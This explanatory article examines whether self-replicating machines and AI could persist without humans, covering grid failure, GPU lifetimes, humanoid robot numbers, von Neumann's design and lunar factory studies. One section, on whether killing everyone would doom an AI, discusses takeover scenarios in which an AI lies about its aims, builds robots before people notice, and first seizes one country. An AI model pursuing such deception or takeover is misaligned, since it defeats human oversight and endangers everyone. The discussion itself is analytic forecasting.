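# Self-replicating machines after human extinction or collapse

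## The question and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself, which can then build more copies. Living things and some computer programs already do this. Engineers have been trying to design physical machines that do it since the mid-twentieth century, but they have not yet produced a large one that builds copies of itself from raw materials.

The question is what would happen to self-replicating machines if nobody were left to run them. Suppose the last person dies while some wind turbines, servers and factory robots are still running. Those machines might wear out. Or some of them, or their descendants, might keep making copies, spread over the planet and crowd out other life. In a milder version, some people survive but lose their industry. The answer depends heavily on which machines existed at the time and what happened to the people.

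### Four starting points

Nearly every machine now running relies on people for fuel, repairs and spare parts. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, debated this dependence with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* They disagree about a good deal, but Lee accepted Cotra's guess that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems now in use. If something like a plague suddenly killed everyone and left today's hardware untouched, the main question would be how long the machines would last.

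If people die out after machines have taken over every job in their own supply chain, extinction removes nothing the machines need. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses its title to mean AI systems and the industry that sustains them, able to keep making copies indefinitely with no humans alive. The outcome then depends on how fast the machines can grow, what stops them, and whether they change along the way. Forecasts of when machines will reach this point differ. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

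Cotra argues that extinction caused by AI mostly presupposes a self-sufficient industry. AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also stop working, so they would need to build that industry first. This assumes that the AI plans well and that its goals require it to survive. A system that misjudged its dependence on people could kill everyone and then stop when the power failed, leaving the machines in the same position as if a plague had killed everyone. If the argument holds, the machines start out under the direction of an AI capable enough to have defeated humanity, which may also be able to control which copies get made.

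Collapse with survivors is the most complicated of the four. Survivors can repair machines, strip them for metal, fight them, or eventually rebuild the industry that made them. Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population could get by with a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as the AI told them. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs still left to humans are spread across so many places. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee also argued that some knowledge is never written down, so if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. If Lee is right, a few thousand survivors living by farming would be nearly useless to machines that need new chips, though they might keep simpler machines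 going.

### What counts as a replicator

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies. It may be a program, a machine, a whole industry or an organism. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea by two researchers in artificial life (the building of lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry), distinguish three kinds:

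- A *standard-replicator* makes faithful copies of itself.
- An *evo-replicator* makes copies that can differ from it in ways their own copies inherit, so that the line can evolve.
- A *maker-replicator* can manufacture other things as well as itself.

A single design can be both a maker and an evolver, but research has tended to pursue the two separately. Work on physical machines has mostly aimed at maker-replicators, and in 2020 it still consisted largely of concepts and prototypes. Its engineers usually treat evolution as a hazard and try to prevent it through design. Work on evolving replicators has been mainly in software, where working examples already exist. A machine population that long outlasted people would probably need features of both. It would have to make tools, power plants and spare parts as well as copies of its machines, and cope with conditions its designers never planned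 for, either by evolving or by redesigning itself.

Taylor and Dorin insist that no system reproduces purely by itself, which the word "self-replicating" tends to hide. Copying takes a suitable structure in a suitable environment, and the environment always supplies something, as a running computer does for a program that copies itself. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their book, explains that how complex a replicator has to be depends on how much its environment supplies. A machine that can leave most of the work to its surroundings can be very simple, but it will copy itself only in surroundings that do that work. One that controls the whole process itself has to be far more complex, but it can reproduce in a wider range of places.

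People are part of the environment of every existing machine. A factory that looks almost fully automatic may still depend on someone who clears a jam once a week. Human extinction would leave such a factory intact but remove part of the environment it needs to keep working.

A group of thousands or millions of different machines could also count as one replicator if together they built a copy of every machine in the group. An industry that outlived its owners would most likely be a replicator of this kind, since no machine in it could replicate on its own.

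### Doubling

A replicator's copy time is the time it needs to make one working copy of itself. If every machine makes one copy per copy time and none breaks, the population doubles every copy time, and one machine becomes 2ⁿ machines after *n* copy times.

| Copy times elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

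This growth is exponential because the number of machines added in each step is proportional to the number already there. Half of the billion machines in the last column appeared during the final copy time, so such a population can look negligible until shortly before it is enormous.

People were making such growth calculations before they had any idea how to build the machines. The German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed an economy of self-copying machines in 1833. According to Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, he worked out its finances by assuming that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, which implies a copy time of about 110 days. Taylor also notes that Etzler did not consider the continued supply of raw materials. Doubling tables usually have this weakness, because doubling continues only while there is enough energy, material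 and space.

A population of self-replicating machines grows if the average machine makes more than one working copy of itself before it fails, and shrinks if it makes fewer. At an average of 0.9 copies, the population falls by about two thirds over ten generations.

### Natural selection

A population can double many times without changing. It can evolve by natural selection only if it meets three conditions, whose standard statement comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of the population must vary. The variation must be at least partly inherited, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The variants must also differ in how many offspring they leave.

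That is Lewontin's later wording. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) required that fitness itself, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that this asks for too much. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives an example in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting fitness.

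These conditions do not require genes or life. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he could point to an experiment. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA into a solution containing the building blocks of RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of the mutants took over. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The molecules evolved even though they were not alive and depended entirely on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied.

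Selection does not need scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become a larger share of the population. In Godfrey-Smith's example, type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Start with one of each, and after ten days there are 1,024 of A and 32 of B. Type A has gone from half of the population to 97% of it, and no individual has harmed another or gone short of anything. Each individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, which is a difficulty for Lewontin's wording because it covers the number of offspring but not how quickly they arrive. For machines that copy themselves, the speed could matter as much as the number.

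Godfrey-Smith also considers a population in which some types die faster than others and none reproduce. This culling changes the mix of types, but it is only one part of natural selection and not enough by itself. If humans suddenly went extinct, today's machines would probably go through the same process. After some decades, sturdy, well-sealed machines would have outlasted flimsy ones, but without copying, no next generation would inherit their durability.

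### Where the idea came from

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of self-copying machines to seventeenth-century arguments over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. The first writers to mention the idea directly were trying to make that view look absurd. By Etzler's time it had become a business plan, and after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 it came to include evolution. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he was then living. Butler argued, perhaps not altogether seriously, that people were creating their own successors. He also considered what would happen to the machines if people ceased to exist. He wrote that they would be "as badly off or even worse", because they relied on people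 to reproduce them and would do so until they developed reproductive organs of their own. This is still a largely accurate account of what would happen to existing machines after a sudden extinction. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) added the idea that machines might reproduce collectively, as an ant colony does. Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, told a Cambridge discussion club about a machine that might make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run the longest. Marshall had described very nearly the same conditions as Lewontin's list a century earlier, but his paper was not published until 1994.

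Fiction writers then explored most of the possible endings, and Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* collects many of them. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a machine looks after all of humanity until its repair apparatus itself falls into disrepair. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) rise against people and surround the factory that makes robots, but they lack the formula for the living material, so they will die out as they break down. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots outlive humanity and try to build more of their kind, but corrode before they succeed. In Robert Moore Williams's *Robots Return* (1938), robots succeed on another planet, and their descendants come back thousands of years later to find out who made them. In 1955, C. L. Moore and Henry Kuttner imagined a collapse in which human society falls into anarchy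 while machines mine, refine, and repair and reproduce themselves. These stories aren't evidence of what would happen, but the difficulty in them is fairly consistently repair and making new parts.

Scientists came to the subject more slowly. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined inhabited globes in space that would build more globes and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He thought this competition would eventually push them out of the solar system. From the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the subject a firm theoretical basis by designing a machine that could build copies of itself and evolve. The first simple replicators in software and hardware followed in the 1950s.

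### The steps the scenario needs

For machines to inherit the Earth in the full sense, several things would have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. Some machines keep running after human upkeep ends, for long enough to matter.
2. They make every part that a copy needs, from materials they can gather themselves.
3. They copy themselves faster than they break down, and go on doing so as energy, materials and space get tighter.
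4. The copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit, without so many errors that the design falls apart.
5. Selection changes the machines in directions that nobody chose, unless they can steer or stop the process.
6. They hold their own against wildlife, which has been copying itself for billions of years, and after a collapse against people too.
7. Some of them leave Earth.

The later steps do not all depend on one another. An industry that copied itself perfectly could spread across the planet, or beyond it, without evolving. Programs could evolve without making any physical parts, for as long as their computers kept running. For physical machines, though, failure at either of the first two steps rules out the later ones, and today's machines depend most on people at those two steps.

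## What would keep running without people

### Power and cooling

If everyone died suddenly, most machines would stop for lack of electricity long before they wore out. The most detailed estimate of how soon the power would fail is in *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a power engineer's answer to a reader's question. The engineer, SDStaff Una, drew on many months spent in control rooms and asked people who run nuclear plants. The middle column of the table fits a sudden extinction, and the right-hand column is closer to a collapse in which some operators survive and still come to work.

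| Type of plant | Nobody in the control room | Operators present, no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days, until pipeline pressure drops | Little or no gas stored on site |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

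Coal plants would stop early because they need constant attention. Bulldozers push the coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant, and full bunkers last between 8 hours and a little over a day. Operators must also respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. These estimates date from a time when coal supplied 51% of US electricity. Its share is much smaller now, but gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants would last only a day or two longer than coal plants.

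Power plants that fail also bring down others. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment, and when it falls short, the frequency of the current drops. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how close Texas came to losing its whole grid during a winter storm in February 2021. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz, 1% under normal, for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, protective relays would have started to disconnect power plants. Operators were cutting off customers to reduce demand, and after an extinction nobody would be there to do that.

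Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, except for occasional rural areas near hydroelectric dams, and that only a few sites would still have power after a week. Restarting the grid would be harder than keeping it going because, as Crump explains, the compressors that push gas to power plants and the signals that let coal trains run both need electricity.

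Some data centres have their own generators, with fuel for a day or two, but their computers could overheat sooner than that. According to Schneider Electric's *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, batteries usually back up the computers but not the fans, pumps and chillers that cool them, and the cooling may not even have generator backup. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* describes a hosting company where a short circuit blew a fuse that the chillers depended on. The temperature rose by about 2°C a minute, and within 15 minutes parts of the building were above 40°C and servers were shutting down. Staff fitted new fuses within 20 minutes. With nobody there to do that, the data centre would have closed for good, probably with most of its computers still in working order. Newer buildings packed with AI chips have only seconds before they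 overheat, according to Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, which adds that the cooling water can get so hot that the chillers are difficult to restart.

### The sites that last longest

Solar power needs no fuel, but most rooftop panels would stop working because ordinary grid-connected systems switch off when the grid does. A message-board thread, *How long would electricity, TV, etc. keep going if all people disappeared?*, lists some devices more likely to keep running, such as off-grid weather stations and the solar-powered flashing signs outside schools in Texas. Manufacturers design panels to last 25 to 30 years, so a few of these small, simple devices might run for decades, but they could not repair anything.

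Computers can also last well when nobody touches them. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre the size of a shipping container off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it on the seabed for two years. Its engineers suspected that oxygen, humidity, temperature changes and jostling by repair staff all cause failures on land. The sealed servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick* page. So upkeep does some harm as well as good, and a well-sealed site with its own power might outlast an ordinary data centre by years. It would still stop working eventually, because nobody could replace failed parts.

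### How quickly the chips would run out

Suppose that some machines do manage to keep the power and cooling on, but cannot make new chips. Take ten million AI chips with a constant failure rate and a mean life of six years. If *N*₀ is the number at the start and *L* is the mean life, the number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−*t*/*L*)

The second row of figures shows what happens if the chips last twice as long.

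| Years without new chips | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life of 6 years | 10 million | 4.3 million | 1.9 million | 360,000 | 13,000 |
| Mean life of 12 years | 10 million | 6.6 million | 4.3 million | 1.9 million | 360,000 |

With the shorter life, half of the remaining chips fail roughly every four years. Keeping ten million chips running would take about 1.7 million new ones a year (10 million ÷ 6).

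AI chips may last longer than six years. AI Impacts, a research group, gives 5 to 7 years as the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. But figures like this describe how long owners keep a chip before replacing it, and owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate that AI chips are profitable for three to five years but may physically last five to ten. Machines without competitors or shareholders could keep using the older chips.

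The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that began operating in 2012. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years and counts 4,220 first failures of the two main kinds, so more than three quarters had no such failure on record. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that, in the best-cooled section of the machine, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air and over 60% of the worst-placed ones were still working after six years, compared with only 37% under the calculation above.

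Titan's failure rate was not constant, so those survival rates cannot be reliably projected decades ahead. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that the GPUs began failing in 2016, when one type of resistor on their circuit boards corroded. Heat and heavy use made failures more likely. A machine population that inherited millions of identical boards could likewise run well for a few years and then have many failures close together. Today's chips also run hotter. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. If that rate held steady and every failure were permanent, the mean life would be about 11 years, close to the lower row of the table.

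Chips that haven't failed need attention too. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of errors in two recent Nvidia models, found that resetting one GPU could mean waiting up to 48 hours for other jobs to finish and the whole machine to reboot. It advises engineers to watch continuously for errors that persist. An AI in control of the computers could do much of this itself, but it would need a robot to swap a circuit board.

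### Self-sufficient AI

To replace their own chips indefinitely, machines would have to run the whole industry behind those chips. Cotra calls AI that could do this self-sufficient, and her January 2026 post divides the work into stages. Just to avoid powering down, AI systems would have to operate robots that repair the power plants, the grid and the buildings. They could at first grow by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. To keep growing after that, they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short. As Yamakawa (2024) points out in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, AI software is easy to copy but has to run on hardware, so a model that copies its own files is no closer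 to replacing a failed chip.

The definition covers what machines are doing as well as what they could do. If AI systems were clever enough to run every power plant but people still did the job, a sudden plague would leave the AI without enough robots in the right places. Cotra does not expect that gap to last long, because AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own work as soon as they could.

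Machines are currently far from self-sufficient. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing people from any major part of the economy would still reduce that part's output to zero. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but neither would harvest anything without people. She uses *adequacy* to mean the point at which machines in a sector can first produce anything by themselves, however slowly. A self-sufficient industry would need adequacy in every sector that AI depends on at the same time.

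Cotra expects such an industry within ten years and thinks five is possible. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she thinks the AI systems would probably carry on for centuries. She explained to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outdo the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s, and that perhaps a year or two later it could be using robots to run the chip factories, make repairs and supply raw materials.

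In the June 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee gave a median forecast of 50 years. Yamakawa suggests that it could take more than a century without human help. That figure deserves little weight, because it comes from asking several chatbots to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies. Cotra and Lee at least give reasons that other people can check.

### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet, but they disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and factories are making more of them every year. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which humans judge with the help of the many touch sensors in their hands.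 Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, suggested that robot hands might combine several kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars do when they use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee also conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Repair is the harder problem for a world without people. Lee contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He also described a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. To do those repairs themselves, robots would need a supply of new motors and enough working time. If each robot breaks down after seven working days and another robot needs one day to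 fix it, repairs use up a seventh of the robots' working time. If each repair takes more than seven days, the robots cannot keep themselves going even if they do nothing else.

The number of humanoids is rising fast. About 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projected over 50,000 for the year. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Other counts for the first half of the year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a research firm's global total of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000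 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a second Chinese industry report that counted over 40,000.

Most of these robots do nothing that would help an industry survive. By Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still about half as efficient as people.

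Ordinary factory robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports 5 million in operation, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. But most of them stay in one spot and do a single job, such as assembling or sorting. They could not get to a broken pump, and few could repair one. Lee expects that for a long time specialised machines will continue to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest.

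How soon humanoids could replace those people depends on how long the growth lasts. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Starting from 50,000 robots in 2026, that would give a total of about 25 million by the end of 2034, before subtracting the broken ones. That is in the range of the tens of millions of people Cotra and Lee think AI now needs. Market forecasts are lower. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects about 510,000 robots a year by 2030, compared with 800,000 under yearly doubling. Durability matters as much as output. At a million new robots a year, the population levels off at 5 million if each robot lasts five years, and at 1 million if each lasts one. Lee told Cotra that sales figures alone would not settle whether to extrapolate the doubling, because cost and repairs could hold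 back robots that people already know how to build. His example was a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed about to become widespread six years ago but still hasn't.

The figure of tens of millions is a guess. Cotra wants someone to count the people AI needs now across its whole supply chain, from mines and power plants to chip factories.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even good robots would need to know what to do. Lee's example is the chip industry, where thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which setting a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and never write it down. Lee therefore guesses that restarting the factories without these people could take decades.

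Cotra replied that AI companies would have trained their systems on these tasks beforehand because doing so would be profitable. If they hadn't, she said, very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure the training would be profitable. He assumed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine work and kept people mainly to fix things, so replacing them would save some salaries without making many more chips. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips exceeded what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could make, and that the pressure to build and run more factories would be enormous.

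The first reply depends on how far automation had got before people disappeared, and would not help machines left behind by a plague today. The second requires time, during which the chips running the AI would be wearing out. If machines took 20 years to restart production, fewer than 4% of their original chips would still work with a mean life of six years, and about 19% with a mean life of twelve. Lee's "decades" was a guess about human engineers, and AI might be much quicker, but it would have to relearn chipmaking with a shrinking supply of chips.

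### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

Like Cotra, AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. It is responding to a scenario from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hostile AI kills everyone on Earth within the same second. The chips an AI needs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which spans many countries and has only a few companies at each step. An AI that killed the people in that chain would depend for its survival on skills it had never tried.

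An AI could practise tasks such as making chips or running its own power grid beforehand, but AI Impacts replies that people would notice this more easily than they could work out whether the AI was lying about its aims. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes a similar point, that people might see an AI's robots and attack them before they were ready. The essay suggests that the AI could get around this by first taking over one country, where, at a guess, building the robots could take about a year.

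Secrecy may not be necessary, though. If Cotra is right about the commercial race, companies will have AI practise all these skills in the open and will pay for the factories. Detection would then offer little protection, because none of this activity would be unusual.

A reader who commented on the AI Impacts piece objected that it never considers how an AI would try to solve the problems, and so misses obvious partial fixes. The most obvious is to scavenge the vast numbers of motors, batteries, solar panels and chips that a dead civilisation would leave behind. In the boldest version, an AI starts with a server, some solar panels and one robot, which builds a second, cruder robot out of car parts, and the number of robots then keeps doubling.

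Sceptics answer that each robot built from scrap would be a little less precise and reliable than the one that built it, and that the first robot would meanwhile wear out. If they are right, the robots would stop replicating after a few generations. Starting with a thousand factory-made robots would make success more likely, since one accident couldn't end the attempt.

Scavenged chips could last longer than the decay table implies, because the table assumes that every chip is running. Suppose an AI runs only 10,000 of its ten million chips and keeps the rest off as spares. At a mean life of six years, about 1,700 chips would fail each year, so the spares would in principle last 6,000 years. Corrosion would ruin them long before that, but even a few decades would be much longer than a data centre running at full capacity would last. People disagree about whether 10,000 chips would be enough.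 Some think the computer in a self-driving car could run a robot, while others think each robot would need thousands of top-end chips.

A small population of machines relying on spare parts could not grow for long, so it would eventually have to make chips. It might not need the most advanced kind. Today's factories use extremely complicated machines to print fine patterns on silicon with light, because that is the cheapest way to make chips by the million. An older technique draws the patterns with a beam of electrons. It is far too slow for mass production, but the equipment is probably simpler, and an AI that had decades to work might accept the delay. Chipmaking would still require pure silicon, and robots able to build and repair the equipment.

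## What a machine population must make to copy itself

Chips may be the hardest parts to replace, but a machine population that outlived people would also need new motors, bearings, cables and seals, and new machines to make them. John von Neumann started with an easier problem, asking whether a machine with an endless supply of ready-made parts could build a copy of itself.

### Von Neumann's design

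*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists some of the usual reasons for thinking a machine couldn't copy itself. One is that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine that builds from plans would need plans of itself. If those plans are part of the machine, they must include plans of the plans, and so on for ever.

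Von Neumann avoided this regress by leaving the plans out of the plans. His machine has four parts:

- A *constructor* builds any machine from a description of it.
- A *copier* duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A *controller* runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- A *description*, on a tape, specifies the other three parts but not itself.

The machine reproduces in three steps:

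1. The constructor follows the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the tape, symbol by symbol.
3. The controller attaches the new tape to the new machine and switches it on.

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses the same tape twice, once as instructions and once as data to copy. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide. Von Neumann had the idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA. A copying error on the tape would pass to all later copies, so these machines could also evolve.

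In von Neumann's first, informal version, the machine moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, throws it back if it isn't the one the tape specifies, and joins the right ones together. He later turned the machine into a pattern on a grid of squares, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes by fixed rules that depend on its neighbours. That version could be proved to work. In 1995, Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first complete implementation, which used slightly different rules. Its tape took up 145,315 squares, about 23 times as many as the machinery, and making one copy took 63 billion steps.

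Von Neumann thought the objection about cars and assembly lines was partly right. *The Next Evolution* quotes his argument that there is "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", so that each machine's offspring is simpler than itself. Above that minimum, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so. Sceptics who expect robots built from scrap to get worse with every generation are in effect assuming that those robots fall below the minimum, but nobody knows what the minimum is for real machines.

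The grid also left out most of what makes the problem hard for engineers. Its machines use no energy, never wear out and produce no waste, and new parts appear from nothing wherever the constructor needs them. A real replicator would have to collect and store its materials and fuel, repair itself, and recycle dead machines before they got in the way. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. For example, if the parts are finished robots that lack only a fuse, a robot that can insert a fuse can reproduce.

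### Making every part

A replicator has *production closure* if it can make all its own parts, and *material closure* if it can gather all the raw materials it needs from its surroundings. A robot colony with a complete set of factories but no source of copper would have only production closure, while a colony with rich mines but no chip plant would have only material closure.

Production closure is difficult because filling one gap tends to open others. A colony that cannot make ball bearings needs a bearing factory, which has parts of its own that the colony may not be able to make. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that everything depends on whether this list of extra parts comes to an end. Suppose a colony starts with *P* kinds of part, and each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that are not yet on the list. If *r* is below 1, the total is

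*P* + *rP* + *r*²*P* + … = *P* ÷ (1 − *r*)

For an initial 1,000 kinds of part, the total is 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Human industry makes all of its own machines, but it is enormous and includes people. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and it still is. They also distinguish between being able to make every part, making enough of them, and making them fast enough. A colony that can make every part it needs will still shrink if it needs two bearings a week and makes only one.

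After human extinction, the machines would have to provide everything needed to copy themselves, but after a collapse, survivors could provide some of it. Freitas and Gilbreath mention that people could live in a factory and help it reproduce, in which case the replicator would be the factory and the people together.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a physical replicator comes from a 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself into a circular factory 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, while mining robots dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant that separates the elements. Other sections of the factory turn these into parts and assemble the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells over the site supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

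Unpacking takes one working year. The factory then makes its own mass in new machinery every working year, so it grows to the equivalent of 512 seeds by the end of the tenth working year and 524,288 by the end of the twentieth. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. Growth would be faster if many machines could work together on each new copy without getting in each other's way, reaching the equivalent of more than 12,000 seeds after ten working years.

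These figures are more starting assumptions than findings. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could foresee launching that much, and picked the one-year copy time for similar reasons. It then checked that rough component estimates were consistent with those choices. The editors call the numbers "only crude estimates".

The work on materials is more informative. For each element, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new machinery:

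soil needed = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × share that the plant recovers)

If an element makes up 1% of the machine and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, each kilogram of machine takes about 11 kilograms of soil. The element that is scarcest relative to the machine's needs determines how much soil the plant must process, because the same soil can supply all the others. The table shows the results for three lists of elements.

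| Materials in the machines | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machine | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design suited to the Moon | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Average US consumption, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

A factory that used all 84 elements might need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would spend so long digging for the rare ones. Yet on any of the three lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90% of each kilogram of machine, so most of the digging is for the last few percent.

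The team suggested that it might be cheaper to send the last 5 to 10% from Earth. Engineers call such supplies "vitamins", and they are typically microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space factories had concluded that 90 to 96% of the material could come from space, but those factories were meant to make other products, not copies of themselves. Machines on an empty Earth would have better ores than lunar soil and plenty of scrap, but nobody could send them vitamins, and they would still do best with designs that used few elements.

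### Living on a fixed stock

Suppose a machine population can make 96% of the mass of each new machine, and takes the other 4% from a stock of parts that people left behind. Each tonne of stock goes into 25 tonnes of machines, so 1,000 tonnes would be enough for 25,000 tonnes of new machines, and then growth would stop. The general formula, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, take from an earlier writer, is

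new machines = stock ÷ (1 − *C*)

where *C* is the share that the machines can make for themselves.

A population that began with 100 tonnes of machines and doubled every year would use up this stock in about eight years. A stock ten times as large would last only three or four years longer. Once the stock ran out, the population would shrink as machines failed, unless it could recover the scarce parts from them. Raising *C* from 96% to 99% would make the same stock last for four times as many machines.

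Percentages by mass can also mislead, because chips weigh very little. Machines might be able to make 99.9% of their own mass and still be unable to build a single working copy once they ran out of salvaged chips.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for a lunar industry that depends on shipments from Earth at first and gradually stops needing them. The first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It makes cruder machines out of poor alloys, about 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, and those make slightly better ones. The third generation builds 90% of its electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of it. The process takes about 20 years and requires launching 12 to 41 tonnes. The resulting industry weighs between 156 and 40,000 tonnes,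 depending mostly on how fast the machines work.

Metzger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the industry could never make its own chips. Chip imports would grow exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades they would cost too much to launch, even though chips are small.

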